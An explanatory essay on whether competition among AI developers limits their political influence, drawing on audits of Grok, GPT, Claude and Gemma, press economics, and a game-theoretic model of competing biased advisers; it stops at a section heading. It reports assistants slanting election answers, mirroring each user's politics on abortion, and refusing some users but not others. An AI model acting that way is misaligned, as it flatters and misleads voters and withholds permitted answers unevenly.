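# Does competition among AI providers limit a developer's political influence?

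## What it would mean for competition to check a developer's influence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the provider is the company that offers the assistant to the public; they are usually the same firm. People ask assistants about candidates, taxes, wars and abortion, and the developer's choices affect the answers. Answers have a slant if they systematically favour one party, policy or interest, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer whose slanted assistant reaches millions of voters could influence some of them.

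Competition could limit a developer's political influence through three mechanisms, each of which can fail separately. Those who argue that no single company will have much influence, because several large firms compete and anyone with suitable hardware can download and alter an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public), often treat the three as one. People have long hoped that a varied press would limit influence in a similar way. This section first describes the influence these mechanisms would have to restrain.

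### How a developer shapes political answers

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) describes how politics can enter at each stage of building a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents, which somebody has to choose. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the data behind three models, which they picked because the collections do not overlap. Most documents had no political lean, but among those that did, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of about 1.7 to 6.3. The stances in the data correlated at 0.88 with the stances the models expressed on eight policy issues.

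Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't establish the cause. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the cause more directly in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the altered model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when they asked in Chinese.

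A model that has only been pre-trained may well respond to "What is the capital of France?" with a question about Germany. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by first showing it thousands of prompts paired with good answers. The developer then has people rank several answers to the same prompt, and adjusts the model towards the kind they ranked highly. These people follow written rules, which have to specify which political questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion.

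*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small open-weight models before and after post-training by asking them which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. In six of the seven, post-training moved the answers in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds of favouring China to about 18 to 1. Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found the lean already present in most models before post-training. Both findings may be right, because Ceron and colleagues tested domestic policy rather than international disputes, and used mostly different models. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that their forced-choice test could miss a lean that a model has but does not show before post-training.

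The quickest way for a developer to change a model's political answers is through the system prompt, which requires no training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. PolitiFact reported that in July 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" and another to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The New York Times put a fixed set of political questions to successive versions of Grok. According to The Decoder, xAI's updates had within days pushed the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so a system prompt evidently does not override everything a model learned in training.

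Many assistants also search the web before answering, so their answers depend heavily on which pages the search returns. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok and one of OpenAI's GPT models to name a single candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of answers and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action for 23%. When the researchers cut off web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). That suggests the search results had a large influence on its choices. OpenAI objected that the test used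 its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The prompt also forbade hedging, so the percentages show how the models lean when pressed to choose, not what a typical voter would get.

Finally, an assistant can decline to answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles County voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for; at first it would not answer. A refusal that depends on who is asking is a political policy, even if refusing looks neutral. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, assigning the user's politics at random. On abortion, GPT took a position and mirrored every user's view, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Marc Faddoul, director of the group AI Forensics, pointed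 out in the Taipei Times that a provider can also use filters to block a question before it reaches the model, or change the answer afterwards, without the user knowing.

### Deliberate steering and unintended slant

Slant is deliberate when somebody at the developer chose its direction, and unintended when it came from the data, the raters or the search results without anyone at the company choosing it. The July 2025 edits to Grok's instructions were deliberate. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The leftward tilt that Ceron and colleagues measured is more likely unintended, since it appears in datasets that different teams assembled separately. Chinese state media is an odd case because the government meant to shape opinion, but the developers who collected the output presumably did not.

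Some slant falls between deliberate and accidental. In July 2025 Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question. According to xAI, as reported by The Decoder (2025), the model inferred, when asked what it "thought", that it should align with the company or its owner. xAI said this was wrong and rewrote the instructions. Perhaps nobody had ordered the behaviour, but a developer that finds a convenient slant and leaves it in place has made a choice. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a slant was chosen, because companies disclose only part of the process, as Timoneda notes, and the same slant could come from one line of instructions or from millions of web pages.

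The distinction matters for competition because the two kinds of slant spread differently. Deliberate steering serves one owner's interests, and a rival's owner will often have different ones. Unintended slant can appear in every model at once if the developers all train on similar text. Ceron and colleagues found that separate pre-training collections contained very similar stances on the eight issues, and adding more developers does little to change that.

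### Dilution, correction and discipline

Dilution means each developer reaches fewer people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million voters ask AI assistants political questions, and that a slanted assistant changes the votes of 2% of its users. A monopolist that slanted its answers would change 20,000 votes. If ten developers split the users evenly and only one slanted its answers, that developer would change 2,000.

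More generally, let $N$ be the number of voters who use assistants, $s_i$ the share of them who use developer $i$, and $b_i$ the average shift among that developer's users, positive towards one party and negative towards the other. Then

$$\text{influence of developer } i = N s_i b_i, \qquad \text{total} = N \sum_i s_i b_i.$$

Dilution shrinks $s_i$ and leaves $b_i$ alone. If all ten developers lean the same way by the same amount, the total is 20,000 votes again, exactly what the monopolist managed, although no single firm accounts for more than 2,000. Nobody dominates the market and the voters have still moved. If five developers lean each way the total is zero, which is better for the election result, though 20,000 people have still changed their votes. (An average also hides something when an assistant mirrors its users, as GPT did on abortion. Its $b_i$ could be near zero while it hardens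 liberals and conservatives alike.)

Dilution requires only many developers of comparable size, with users spread among them. The number of developers matters more than the number of apps, because ten apps built on one model will tend to share any slant from its training. Dilution also discourages steering less than one might expect. A firm with a tenth of the users gets a tenth of the reward, but steering takes almost no effort when it can be done with a sentence in a system prompt.

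Correction affects $b_i$ instead, because rivals' answers expose the error. Suppose an assistant tells a voter that a candidate opposed a flood-defence bill. The voter asks a second assistant, which reports that the candidate voted for it. The voter then looks up the roll call. Correction requires that the voter consult more than one source, that the second assistant not repeat the mistake, and that the voter have some way to find out which answer is right.

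A false claim about a vote is easier for users to detect than a subtle slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes political slant through selective caveats, uneven scrutiny and differences of tone, and argues that users will often struggle to detect it in any single response. Someone has to compare the answers to matching questions about the left and the right. Slant in refusals is even harder to detect, because a person who is refused cannot know that someone with different politics got an answer.

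However, a few researchers or journalists who compare rival models can inform many people who would never run such tests, so correction does not require every voter to check. Convovo's comparison was striking because two rivals gave opposite answers, and it would have been impossible with only one developer in the market.

Discipline is the threat of losing customers. For example, an assistant might start to favour its developer's position whenever someone asks about taxes on data centres. If a fifth of its subscribers noticed, disliked it and moved to a rival, the developer might withdraw the change. Discipline requires more of users, who have to notice the slant and mind it more than they value how well the assistant writes their emails or code. They also need an acceptable alternative that they can switch to without losing much. And the lost revenue has to outweigh what the slant is worth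 to the developer, which might be a lot if its owner has large political stakes. If those conditions hold, discipline is the strongest of the three, because the threat alone may keep the developer from introducing a slant, without any users having to leave.

Competition discourages only the slant that users dislike, and some users like the slant they get. A developer that loses liberal users but gains conservative ones by leaning right has no commercial reason to stop.

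### How much people rely on assistants now

None of this matters much unless people use assistants for politics. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Around four in ten used them to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news. A later Pew survey, from August, found that 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before, while 65% never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). In October, weeks before the midterms, just 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

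Figures from other countries are similar. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people across the many countries it surveys use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, with 1% naming AI as their main source. Among chatbot users, 44% trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 20% of the public as a whole. Part of that gap must exist because people who distrust chatbots tend not to use them for news. Even so, the people a slanted assistant reaches trust it more than the average citizen would.

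For now, these figures set a fairly low upper limit on influence through news, but they probably understate exposure to political content. A person who asks why rents are rising may get a political answer without thinking of it as news or election research. Two years ago, the UK's AI Security Institute asked more broadly about political information around the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used AI to find it.

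Search engines also place AI summaries above their results. Six in ten US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read these summaries, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% come across them at least sometimes. Probably few of those readers chose the model that wrote the summary, since it came with the search engine, and this makes it harder for them to discipline the model's developer.

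### What a judge has to settle, and in what order

An assessment of whether competition limits a developer's influence should start with how concentrated use is. If one developer has most of the users, there is little dilution, so any limit must come almost entirely from correction and discipline. Those depend on whether people compare assistants and leave a slanted one. Comparing helps only if different developers' models give independent answers, because a second opinion from a model with the same lean will seem to confirm the first.

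Where the large commercial assistants share a political slant, downloadable models might offer an alternative, but only if people use them and whoever adapts them removes the models' original slant. The last question is how much influence the developer still has, which depends on both the number of users and the size of the effect on each one. Even if competition halved a developer's influence, what remained could be enough to decide a close election.

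## What competition among newspapers and broadcasters has and has not done

The idea that competition among speakers can keep any one of them from misleading the public is much older than AI. It began as an argument against censorship, and economists have since worked out when it also applies to private media owners.

### The free-press argument

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued against silencing any opinion. The opinion might be true, and if it is false, people who never hear it defended forget why they reject it. Mill thought that each side usually holds part of the truth, and that as long as the popular side is one-sided, the unpopular side should have one-sided defenders too. His argument therefore allows every speaker to be one-sided, provided that opposing speakers get a hearing.

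In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of radicals who had distributed leaflets against American military intervention in Russia. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that the best test of truth is whether an idea can get itself "accepted in the competition of the market". American lawyers have relied on the image of a marketplace of ideas ever since. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008), a review of the economics, cites a count of 126 Supreme Court opinions that allude to the image.

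Holmes was writing about the power of the state, and so for the most part was Mill. The Supreme Court of the United States applied their argument to private companies in *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative through which more than 1,200 newspapers pooled their news. Its by-laws barred members from selling that news to outsiders and let them obstruct the admission of competitors. A newcomer to the morning market in New York would have had to pay over $1.4 million to join. The publishers argued that freedom of the press protected these arrangements. The Court disagreed, holding that the First Amendment assumes the public benefits from information "from diverse and antagonistic sources", and that private firms have no constitutional right to combine to keep others from publishing.

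The AP case is the closest legal precedent for the idea that competition should check an AI developer, and it also shows a weakness in counting competitors. Papers bound by the AP's rules already had about 83% of the country's daily newspaper circulation. Opening the AP to newcomers would help more papers survive, but they would print many of the same dispatches, so readers in a city with five papers might still have only one source for a story. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that extra evidence brings people closer to the truth only if it is independent of what they already have, and that a single conscientious monopolist could in principle gather all the independent evidence itself. The case for competition therefore has to rest on how rivalry changes the incentives of owners, editors and anyone who wants to pressure them.

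### Why many outlets are harder to silence than one

In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, Besley and Prat (2006) calculate what a government would have to pay to suppress a scandal that every newspaper already knows about. In their model, $n$ outlets hold the same verifiable bad news about an incumbent. The story is worth $a$ in sales and advertising, split equally among the outlets that print it. If any outlet prints it, all voters find out. The incumbent can offer each outlet a payment to keep quiet.

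One might expect silence to get cheaper per outlet as outlets multiply, since each of ten papers would earn only $a/10$ if they all ran the story. But consider a paper whose nine rivals have all taken the money. If it refuses, it alone has the story, and it earns the whole of $a$. The incumbent therefore has to offer every outlet at least $a$, and there is no point in paying only some of them, because the story would come out anyway. Bribes and favours also lose value on the way (they are risky and often clumsy), so let it cost the incumbent $\tau$ to get one unit of benefit to an outlet. If staying in office is worth $r$, the incumbent buys silence only when

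$$n\,\tau\,a \le r.$$

Suppose the story is worth 10 million to a paper that has it alone, $\tau$ is 1, and the incumbent values re-election at 45 million. Silencing four outlets costs 40 million, so the incumbent pays. Silencing five would cost 50 million, so the incumbent gives up and the story appears. Besley and Prat get a similar result when the bribe is access to politicians, because an interview is worth little to a paper if all its rivals get one too.

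The publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, fits the model fairly well. In 1971 the Nixon administration obtained an injunction that stopped The New York Times from printing them. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, offered them to the three main television networks, and all three refused. The Washington Post accepted. As Gentzkow and Shapiro recount, the government's lawyer then conceded to the Supreme Court that an injunction on material already published would be "useless". One willing outlet was enough, but Ellsberg's second attempt would have failed if the three networks had been the only outlets left.

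Besley and Prat compared 88 countries, counting newspaper ownership as concentrated if the top five outlets held more than 75% of the market. Heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years in the concentrated countries and 5.3 in the others. Corruption was also worse in the concentrated countries, at 3.5 against 2.4 on a scale that runs to 6. But entrenched governments may drive independent papers out of business, and Besley and Prat do not claim that concentration caused these differences.

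In the model, competition offers less protection against threats. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that a government could in principle deter any number of outlets by threatening a punishment severe enough to frighten them all, because it would never have to carry it out. Pressure on AI developers could easily take this form.

A developer that wants to hide something about itself is in roughly the same position as an incumbent politician trying to keep a story out of the news. It controls what its own assistant tells people, but it would have to buy the silence of every rival that would gain from telling them. This protection depends heavily on the assumption that a report from one outlet is enough to inform all voters.

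### When rivals deter an owner from misleading readers

Many owners are tempted to slant or suppress news even without government inducement. In the 1870s the New York Sun reported that a group of congressmen, mainly Republicans, had taken bribes in what became known as the Crédit Mobilier scandal. Democratic papers took up the story, while the Republican Albany Evening Journal called it a libel "invented by knaves". For some weeks, people who read only Republican papers were much less likely to learn the main facts, but Republican papers eventually reported as many of them as Democratic papers did. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that Republican editors expected some of their readers to find out anyway and to stop trusting a paper that had hidden the truth.

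Rivalry between newspapers helped readers here get the facts in two ways. People who took both a Republican and a Democratic paper, which was common in large cities, could use one to correct the other. Later, the Republican papers reported the facts even to their most loyal readers because their reputations were at risk if they didn't.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved a general version of the first effect in 1986, in a model that Gentzkow and Shapiro summarise. A reader learns the truth if they see every provider's report and, whatever the truth is, at least one provider wants it known. The result depends on providers having opposed interests, so ten Republican papers could not have substituted for one Democratic paper. It does not guarantee that each additional competitor helps the reader.

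Competition also lets readers compare one paper's coverage with another's. A monopoly paper that misses a story, or leaves out the awkward part, seldom looks bad because its readers don't know what they missed. Once a competitor prints the story, the omission is obvious, so a paper that cares about its reputation has a reason to pay for proper reporting.

Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that outlets can expose each other's omissions only if they cover the same events and at least some people learn the facts that both report. The outlets need not compete for customers. Few people choose between the Boston Globe and the Los Angeles Times, but each can report what the other leaves out. Even a tiny outlet can matter. When The New York Times hesitated over the Pentagon Papers, its executive editor threatened to print them in the Vineyard Gazette, a very small paper he owned, and bigger papers would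 surely have copied them from there. Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude that market-share indices measure this kind of competition poorly.

That conclusion helps the optimists about AI, since it means a little-used assistant could in principle expose a dominant one. But the Vineyard Gazette had power because other papers reprint news. When an assistant gives a more accurate answer than ChatGPT, the answer goes to the person who asked, and ChatGPT doesn't routinely pass it on to its own users.

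By the time Gentzkow and Shapiro wrote, the market seems to have constrained American newspapers fairly tightly. In their earlier study of daily papers, neither the owner's identity nor the party in power detectably affected a paper's slant. The papers still slanted their news, however, and readers preferred papers that shared their politics.

### Slant that readers want

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) describes two hypothetical reports of an official announcement that unemployment has risen from 6.1% to 6.3%. Neither contains a false statement. The first, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", says that 200,000 more people are out of work and quotes an economist who blames the president. The second, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", says that unemployment is "inching up" and quotes a strategist who thinks it is a good time to buy shares.

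Their model explains why papers would write this way even if no owner or politician asked them to. A paper receives data $d$, adds a slant $s$, and reports the news $n = d + s$. A reader who already believes $b$, and pays a price $P$, gets

$$U = \bar{u} - \chi s^2 - \phi\,(n-b)^2 - P,$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the basic value of reading the news, $\chi$ is how much the reader dislikes slant, and $\phi$ is how much she dislikes being contradicted. If $\phi$ is zero, nobody slants. A monopolist is then exactly as accurate as two competing papers, and the only effect of competition is a lower price. If $\phi$ is positive, some slant pleases the reader. Setting the derivative of $U$ with respect to $s$ to zero gives the slant she likes best:

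$$s = \frac{\phi}{\chi+\phi}\,(b-d).$$

With $\chi = \phi$, she is happiest with a report halfway between the data and what she already believed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the economy is scored so that 0 means no change, and the data give a score of −2, a slight decline. In one country, half the readers are pessimists who expect −10 and half are optimists who expect +6. In another, everyone expects +6. If a country has only one paper, it slants towards the average belief of its readers. If the divided country has two papers, one serves the pessimists and the other the optimists.

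| Readers expect | Papers | Reports | Error from reading one paper | Error from averaging both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half −10, half +6 | One | −2 | 0 | n/a |
| Half −10, half +6 | Two | −6 and +2 | 4 | 0 |
| All +6 | One | +2 | 4 | n/a |
| All +6 | Two | +2 and +2 | 4 | 4 |

In the divided country, the second paper makes everyone who reads only one paper worse informed, though they all enjoy their paper more. Only someone who reads both still gets the right answer. In the united country, the second paper doesn't improve accuracy, and readers gain nothing from reading both. This is why Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does. My numbers would be wrong as a forecast, because rival papers take even more extreme positions in the full model.

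The errors in the second row also cancel exactly only if the two groups are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the figure in the data had been +2, the two papers would have reported −4 and +4, and their average would still have been off by 2.

How much rivals can restrain this kind of slant depends on why readers like agreeable news. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe two possibilities. Some readers knowingly trade accuracy for comfort or entertainment, and do not mind if a rival exposes their favourite source's inaccuracies. Others think that sources which agree with them are more accurate. This can be rational, since anyone sure that Elvis Presley is dead has reason to trust a paper less if it reports that he is alive. Their paper *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005) models the second kind of reader. In the model, papers slant their news towards these readers' beliefs to look reliable,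 but they do so less when readers get independent evidence of the truth, which competing outlets can supply.

Competition should therefore work best against false claims and omissions that someone can later expose. It is much less certain to help against spin, which is hard to expose and appeals to part of the audience.

### What slanted news has done to votes

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson, in *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), studied how voting changed when American daily newspapers opened or closed, mainly from 1869 to 1928. An additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and the first newspaper in a market accounted for most of the effect. They found no evidence that partisan newspapers changed the parties' vote shares, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

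That is reassuring to anyone who worries about powerful publishers, but competition may not be the reason. Papers of the period often declared their party openly, and many readers presumably chose one they already agreed with. A Republican paper read mostly by Republicans could change few votes.

Cable news, however, appears to influence how people vote. People watch a channel more if it has a low number on their cable system, and Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used this as a natural experiment. Channel numbers did not correlate with the demographic traits that predict viewing and voting, nor with how much local satellite customers watched the same channels. Differences in voting that correlate with channel number are therefore probably caused by viewing. Among viewers who watched Fox News for 2.5 more minutes a week because it had a lower channel number, the Republican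 vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points.

The 0.3-point figure applies to those viewers, and so small a change would have less effect on the whole electorate. Over years of ordinary viewing, the effects could add up. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association in an interview that removing one channel would, in their model, swing vote shares by up to 6 or 7 percent in later years. That estimate deserves less confidence than the 0.3 points because it relies on the model's assumptions about how viewers choose channels and how their views change. Still, Fox News had some influence even though it competed with CNN and MSNBC and viewers could easily switch between them.

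### The case for trusting competition among chatbots

The legal scholar Jiawei Zhang makes the fullest argument for extending this to AI. In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), he argues that enough competition among sources of information can substantially reduce the risks of bias, misinformation and harmful content, and that governments should not ban or license chatbot output to address problems the market can handle. He distinguishes an internal market, where chatbots compete with each other, from an external one, where they compete with search engines, newspapers, television and other sources of information.

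In the internal market, Zhang stresses that users can easily switch chatbots. A chatbot does not become more useful to one person because others use it, so people are not tied to the most popular one, and they can use several at once. He considers the objection that the leader's user data will keep it ahead, as it may have done in search, and replies that chatbots learn mostly from public text. He also thinks people notice a bad answer more readily than a badly ranked page of search results. Two or three strong rivals might be enough to constrain a leader, and ChatGPT had more than ten when he wrote.

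The external market matters even more to Zhang's case, because it would remain even if every chatbot had the same fault. He cites evidence that people turned mainly to established news outlets during the Covid-19 pandemic and tended to disbelieve headlines labelled as AI-generated. He argues that it is enough for some users to be critical, because companies will not want to lose them.

Zhang responds to the worry that people will rely on a chatbot so much that they stop checking, arguing that loyalty to a good product is harmless and that its more critical customers will leave if it gets worse. This is a reasonable answer about quality in general, but it is weaker about political slant, which some customers like. The argument works only for faults that users can recognise and dislike. Gentzkow and Shapiro found the same limit for newspapers.

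He accepts that markets can fail in other ways. A chatbot that provides a newspaper's articles for free takes revenue from the paper, and over time there may be less journalism to check the chatbot against. He also supports transparency rules and audits, so even the fullest case for competition includes some regulation.

### How an assistant differs from a newspaper

A newspaper prints the same front page for all its readers, and its rivals can read it too, whereas an AI assistant answers one person at a time, usually in private. If the assistant misleads a voter about a candidate's record, competitors do not see the answer and so cannot rebut it. Models of press competition depend on a story in one outlet reaching everybody, or on outlets covering the same events in view of the same readers. Private conversations do not meet either condition very well.

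An assistant's answers also vary with the user. A paper has to choose one slant for all its readers, which is why the single paper in the divided country above ended up in the middle. A single assistant that can infer a user's politics can give the pessimist −6 and the optimist +2. Worse, if two competing assistants both adapt to the same pessimist, both will tell her −6, and she gains nothing by consulting the second. Timoneda found that GPT mirrored each user's view on abortion, which suggests this could happen in practice.

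Assistants also have no visible editor. Readers of the Albany Evening Journal knew that it was a Republican paper and could discount what it printed about Republicans. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, too, papers announce their slant before anyone buys them. Few users know what instructions their assistant has received, and its even tone gives them few clues about its slant. When CBS News broadcast a report based on forged documents about George W. Bush's military service, the network dismissed or forced out the people responsible. If a slant emerged from millions of web pages, there may be no such person, and no obvious way for critics to assign blame or for the company to fix the problem.

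In one respect, though, assistants are easier to check than newspapers were, because any journalist or researcher can put the same questions to a public assistant and all its competitors. Nobody could test how the Albany Evening Journal would have covered the scandal if the congressmen had been Democrats, but a researcher can swap the parties in a question to an assistant, repeat it a thousand times and count the differences. Researchers can also pose as users with different politics to see whether the answers change. Convovo compared Grok with GPT without needing either company's cooperation. Such tests partly make up for the lack of a shared front page, because they turn private answers into a public record that rivals and reporters can use.

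Such audits are a good substitute only if the tested assistant behaves like the one people use at home. OpenAI disputed this in Convovo's case, and invented users lack the months of stored conversations that real users may have. A provider can also rewrite a system prompt overnight, so even a careful audit may quickly become outdated. The results also have to reach voters, mostly through the newspapers, broadcasters and websites that make up Zhang's external market. If assistants take over much of that audience, they will weaken the main way people could learn that an assistant is slanted.

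## When competing, biased AI advisers still serve the user

Few people expect an AI developer to want exactly what its users want. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a user who can turn to several biased assistants still does nearly as well as she would with a single assistant that fully shared her aims. The biases may be large, but they have to differ in the right way. This is probably the most precise argument that competition limits developers' influence, and its assumptions are explicit enough to compare with what happens when people ask AI for political advice.

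### A judge and two lawyers

The proof builds on Bayesian persuasion, a theory the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In this theory, an adviser who wants to influence a listener's decision chooses in advance what to reveal in each situation. The listener knows this policy and draws the correct conclusions from whatever she hears. The adviser therefore cannot fool her outright, but he can choose a policy that withholds a lot of information.

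Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who thinks there is a 2/3 chance that a defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer both know whether he is guilty. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores only if the judge convicts, getting 2 if the defendant is guilty and 1 if he is innocent. The defence lawyer scores only if the judge acquits, getting 2 if the defendant is innocent and 1 if he is guilty.

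Suppose each lawyer believes he is the judge's only source. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. A defendant reported "innocent" is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. Her average score is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everybody without listening to either lawyer.

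Now suppose the lawyers know about each other. The prosecutor is getting convictions for only half of the guilty defendants, which earns him 2/3 on average. By telling the truth he would convict all of them and earn 4/3, so silence is no longer his best policy. The lawyers are in a Nash equilibrium when neither could do better by changing only his own policy. In every equilibrium of this game, the judge gets the full 2. Having two sources with opposite biases helped her only once each lawyer took the other into account.

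Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) analyzed persuasion by any number of advisers in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. An adviser can add to what the others reveal but cannot take anything away, so no outcome is stable if some adviser would prefer a more informative one. Adding advisers or moving two advisers' preferences further apart therefore never makes the set of possible equilibria less informative.

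With two or more advisers, full disclosure is always one possible equilibrium, even if none of them wants it. If one adviser reveals everything, the others can't hide anything, so they have no reason to change what they do. But advisers who all prefer secrecy would presumably settle on an equilibrium where they all keep quiet, so a useful guarantee has to cover every equilibrium. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) proves such a guarantee for advisers whose interests are exactly opposed, but Collina and colleagues point out that it cannot apply when there are more possible states of the world than choices. A voter with two candidates and hundreds of relevant facts is in that position.

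### The game between providers and a user

Collina and colleagues replace the lawyers with AI providers, and the single report with a conversation. Imagine a voter deciding how to vote on a measure to cap rents. The game has five steps:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its assistant will reply at every point in any conversation. In practice, it releases a model with fixed parameters.
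2. The user sees these rules and picks the best way to question the assistants and to act on their answers.
3. Chance settles the facts. The user knows some of them, $x_A$ (her own rent, say), and the assistants know others, $x_B$ (studies of rent caps elsewhere). Nobody observes the state of the world $y$, which here is what the cap would actually do.
4. The user talks to each assistant privately for a fixed number of rounds and updates her beliefs.
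5. She takes an action $a$. She receives $u_A(a,y)$ and provider $i$ receives $U_i(a,y)$, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

Providers in this game care only about what the user does. They earn nothing from having her as a customer, and they care about her vote even if she never opens their app. The model therefore describes an owner with political goals better than a firm that just wants subscriptions.

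### The market alignment condition

The theorems all require that some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own. Formally, there must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that sum to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and every state

$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The constant doesn't affect anyone's choices, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best mix falls short. Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. One company's sale is another's loss, so if all the companies take part, the average of their aims is the same as the doctor's aim.

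For a political version, let $u$ be the user's aim and $b$ a bias, such as a bonus that a provider gets if she votes for a certain party. One provider wants $u+b$. Another wants $u-3b$, so it leans the other way and three times as hard. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4,

$$\tfrac34\,(u+b)+\tfrac14\,(u-3b)=u,$$

and the condition holds with $\varepsilon = 0$. Equal weights would have given $u-b$, but it is enough that some weights work. The user does not need to know them, and nobody ever averages any answers. Opposing newspapers cancelled out only when their errors were equal in size, whereas here unequal biases are harmless.

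Now suppose the two providers want $u+b$ and $u+2b$. If the first has weight $w$, the mix is $u+(2-w)b$. Since $w$ cannot exceed 1, a bias of at least $b$ remains. Adding more firms biased in the same direction, such as one that wants $u+3b$, cannot remove this bias. Adding a single firm biased even slightly in the opposite direction would make it possible for some mix to equal $u$.

The reason this matters shows up in the proof, which is short in the two-firm case. Suppose the firms that want $u+b$ and $u-3b$ are in equilibrium, and consider what would happen if one of them switched to the policy of an ideal adviser. Let $\Delta u$ be the user's average gain and $\Delta b$ the change in $b$. Neither firm wants to switch, so

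$$\Delta u+\Delta b\le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta u-3\,\Delta b\le 0.$$

Adding 3/4 of the first inequality to 1/4 of the second gives $\Delta u \le 0$, so the ideal adviser would not improve on what the user already has. Honest advice that hurts one firm's cause helps the other's, so one of them would already have offered it. This reasoning fails if the firms' objectives are $u+b$ and $u+2b$, because both favor the same cause. If honest advice would raise $u$ by 1 and lower $b$ by 2, the firms would lose 1 and 3 by giving it, so both keep misleading the user.

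When the condition holds only approximately, the user can lose up to $2\varepsilon$ compared with the ideal. Suppose the bias $b$ is worth 0.2 if she votes for the favoured party and 0 otherwise. If both firms favour the same party, the best available mix has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, so she is sure to come within 0.2 of the ideal. The second firm does not improve this guarantee, because a monopolist that wanted $u+b$ would also never sacrifice more than 0.2 of her interests, the most it could gain from the bias.

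Real developers can be biased on several issues at once. Suppose $b$ is a bias on economic policy and $d$ is one on social policy, and two firms want $u+b+d$ and $u-b+d$. Their economic biases oppose each other, but any weighted average of their aims still contains all of $d$. For example, Grok's answers after the July 2025 updates leaned right on the economy and left on abortion. A model's answers aren't the same as its developer's aims, but if xAI's aims did match those answers and every rival leaned left on every issue, users would have a guarantee on taxes but not on abortion.

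Collina and colleagues also consider unintended biases. If each developer tries to serve the user but errs at random, the errors average out as the number of models grows. With two options, ten possible states, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 335 as a sufficient number of models. Fewer might be enough, because the formula weights every model equally, but 335 is far more than the handful of developers that most people rely on. The errors also have to be independent. If similar training data biases every model in the same direction, as the findings of Ceron and colleagues suggest it may, adding models won't remove the shared error.

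### What each guarantee assumes about the user

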